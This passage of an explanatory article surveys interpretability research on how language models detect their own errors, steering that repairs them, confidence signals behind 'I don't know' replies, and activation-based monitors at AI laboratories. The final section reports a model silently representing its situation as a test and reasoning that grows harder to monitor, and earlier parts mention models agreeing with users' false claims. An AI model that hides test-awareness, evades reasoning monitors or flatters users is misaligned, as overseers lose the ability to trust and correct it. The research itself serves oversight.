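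#### Repairing them

The researchers then used disagreement to trigger steering. When the probe and the model disagree, the method moves the activation h from the model's answer towards the probe's:

new activation = h + α · |h| · (μ_probe − μ_model) / |μ_probe − μ_model|

Here μ_probe is the average activation over training trials whose correct answer is the task the probe decodes, and μ_model is the same average for the task the model outputs. The strength α was 0.5. When the two tasks match, the activation does not change.

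This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average and by 43 in Pythia-1.4B. It also made between 3% and 36% of the right answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe's output sometimes conflicted with them. Random directions of the same length repaired 2% to 18% of the failures.

Steering towards the known right answer shows how much the chosen layer can affect the model's output. This steering repaired every failure in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. A separate replication on four small models from other families, with the layer and steering strength fixed in advance, repaired 13% to 38%. A better probe would hardly help at the layers where steering repaired so few failures.

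The repair's success is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge than it appears. Steering the model towards "paint" can make it write "paint" whether or not it had linked that word to the farmer. The evidence that the model had made this link comes from the probe, and steering then supplies the probe's answer to later layers. A program could get a similar benefit by reporting the probe's answer directly.

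The contrast with the medical study is understandable, because Ravulapalli and colleagues could steer towards a specific word from a list of 25 and tell exactly when the model had written it. No comparable target exists for a paragraph of medical advice, or for a reply that explains to a user why Sydney is not the capital of Australia.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Models sometimes correct themselves without steering, which requires some signal that the first answer was wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) explain this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* using a distinction from decision neuroscience. In a first-order system, one signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it, whereas in a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation.

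Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4, and answers "Sydney". In a first-order system, its confidence in that answer is the same 0.6, so Sydney is still its best answer. A second-order system evaluates "Sydney" again after producing it, much as a person who can't recall a name can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. If the new evaluation gives Sydney 0.3 and Canberra 0.7, it supports changing the answer to Canberra.

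Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. They then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random variation between attempts did not cause the improvement.

Gemma endorsed 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always offered a new one, and about a third of the new answers were right. The net gain was 3.7 points, or only about 15% of the original errors.

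Gemma's bias towards "yes" weakened when it judged wrong answers it had not written, and its sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.67 to between 2.57 and 5.08, depending on how plausible the answers were. This suggests that some of the bias is specific to its own answers. However, the test did not include a user insisting that the wrong answers were right.

#### Evidence for a separate signal

Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability the model had assigned to an answer did not predict whether it would later reject that answer (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did (AUROC 0.74). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a first-order account can't explain error detection.

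That conclusion is too strong for detection in general, because a first-order system can still flag an answer as doubtful when even its best option has a low probability. Across all questions, the answer's probability predicted whether it was right slightly better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. Stated confidence better predicted Gemma's assessment of the answer, so part of the result is that the model's two reports about itself agree.

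The internal evidence is more direct. Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma's activations at the line break immediately after its answer. Gemma processes this token before the request to check its work, so the request can't have influenced the activations. At layer 30 of 62, the probe predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of visible signals.

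This probe predicts whether the model will report an error, not whether the answer is false. Its success shows that a signal formed after the answer usually matches the later report, but not that Gemma also registered the 68% of errors it endorsed. For those answers, the signal at the line break mostly predicted approval.

Activation patching showed that the signal can affect the report. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, so Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring some later tokens had no effect, although probes could decode the same information from them.

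Removing the line-break activation alone had little effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. At layer 27, removing the last answer token left d′ at 0.82, and removing both left it at 0.31. The main results also held in Qwen2.5-7B.

The signal was much worse at predicting whether a correction would succeed. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be right. The probe did better than the visible signals, which were all near chance, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which answers to revise.

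### When models say "I don't know"

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) probed six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. It defined a correctness direction as the difference in mean activation between questions the model later answered correctly and those it got wrong.

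On trivia, the direction predicted success with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83. In five of the six models, a classifier that saw only the question's text did slightly better, which suggests that much of the signal reflected how hard the question was. But the direction usually transferred to new subjects better than the text classifier did. On questions about which country a city is in, the direction scored 0.73 to 0.88, while the text classifier scored 0.66 to 0.71. On GSM8K, which consists of math word problems, the direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60.

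Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" to a question, although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. Correctness scores were lowest for these questions, below those for questions the model got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model replies "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

This pattern arises partly because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when fitting the direction, so those replies helped define the low end of the scale. They did not steer the models, so the correlation does not show that a low score causes a model to reply "I don't know".

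If the interpretation is right, it may help explain the odd refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model could be declining questions whose answers it can't recall, many of which are answerable. A hypothetical question doesn't require recalling a particular fact, so the model might not decline it even when the activations mark it as unanswerable.

Neither a low score before the answer nor a user's false claim involves a mistake the model has already made. The low score predicts failure, whereas the false claim gives the model something specific to reject. A model could be confident that Australia's capital is Canberra and still agree with a user who says Sydney, and its score for the question would not predict this error.

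### Monitors at frontier laboratories

Developers can also use internal signals to alert people without changing the model's answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains why it has moved towards such monitors. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less as Anthropic's models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

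A linear probe can detect only the property its labels define. Anthropic has developed tools that describe an activation in ordinary language, which could reveal problems that nobody has labelled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

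Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. In a conversation about Australia, a similar tool might describe the user's claim as wrong while the model's reply agreed with it. This check would be more flexible than a truth probe and would not require labelled false claims.

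A description can help to rebuild an activation without being accurate, and the training does not directly reward accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
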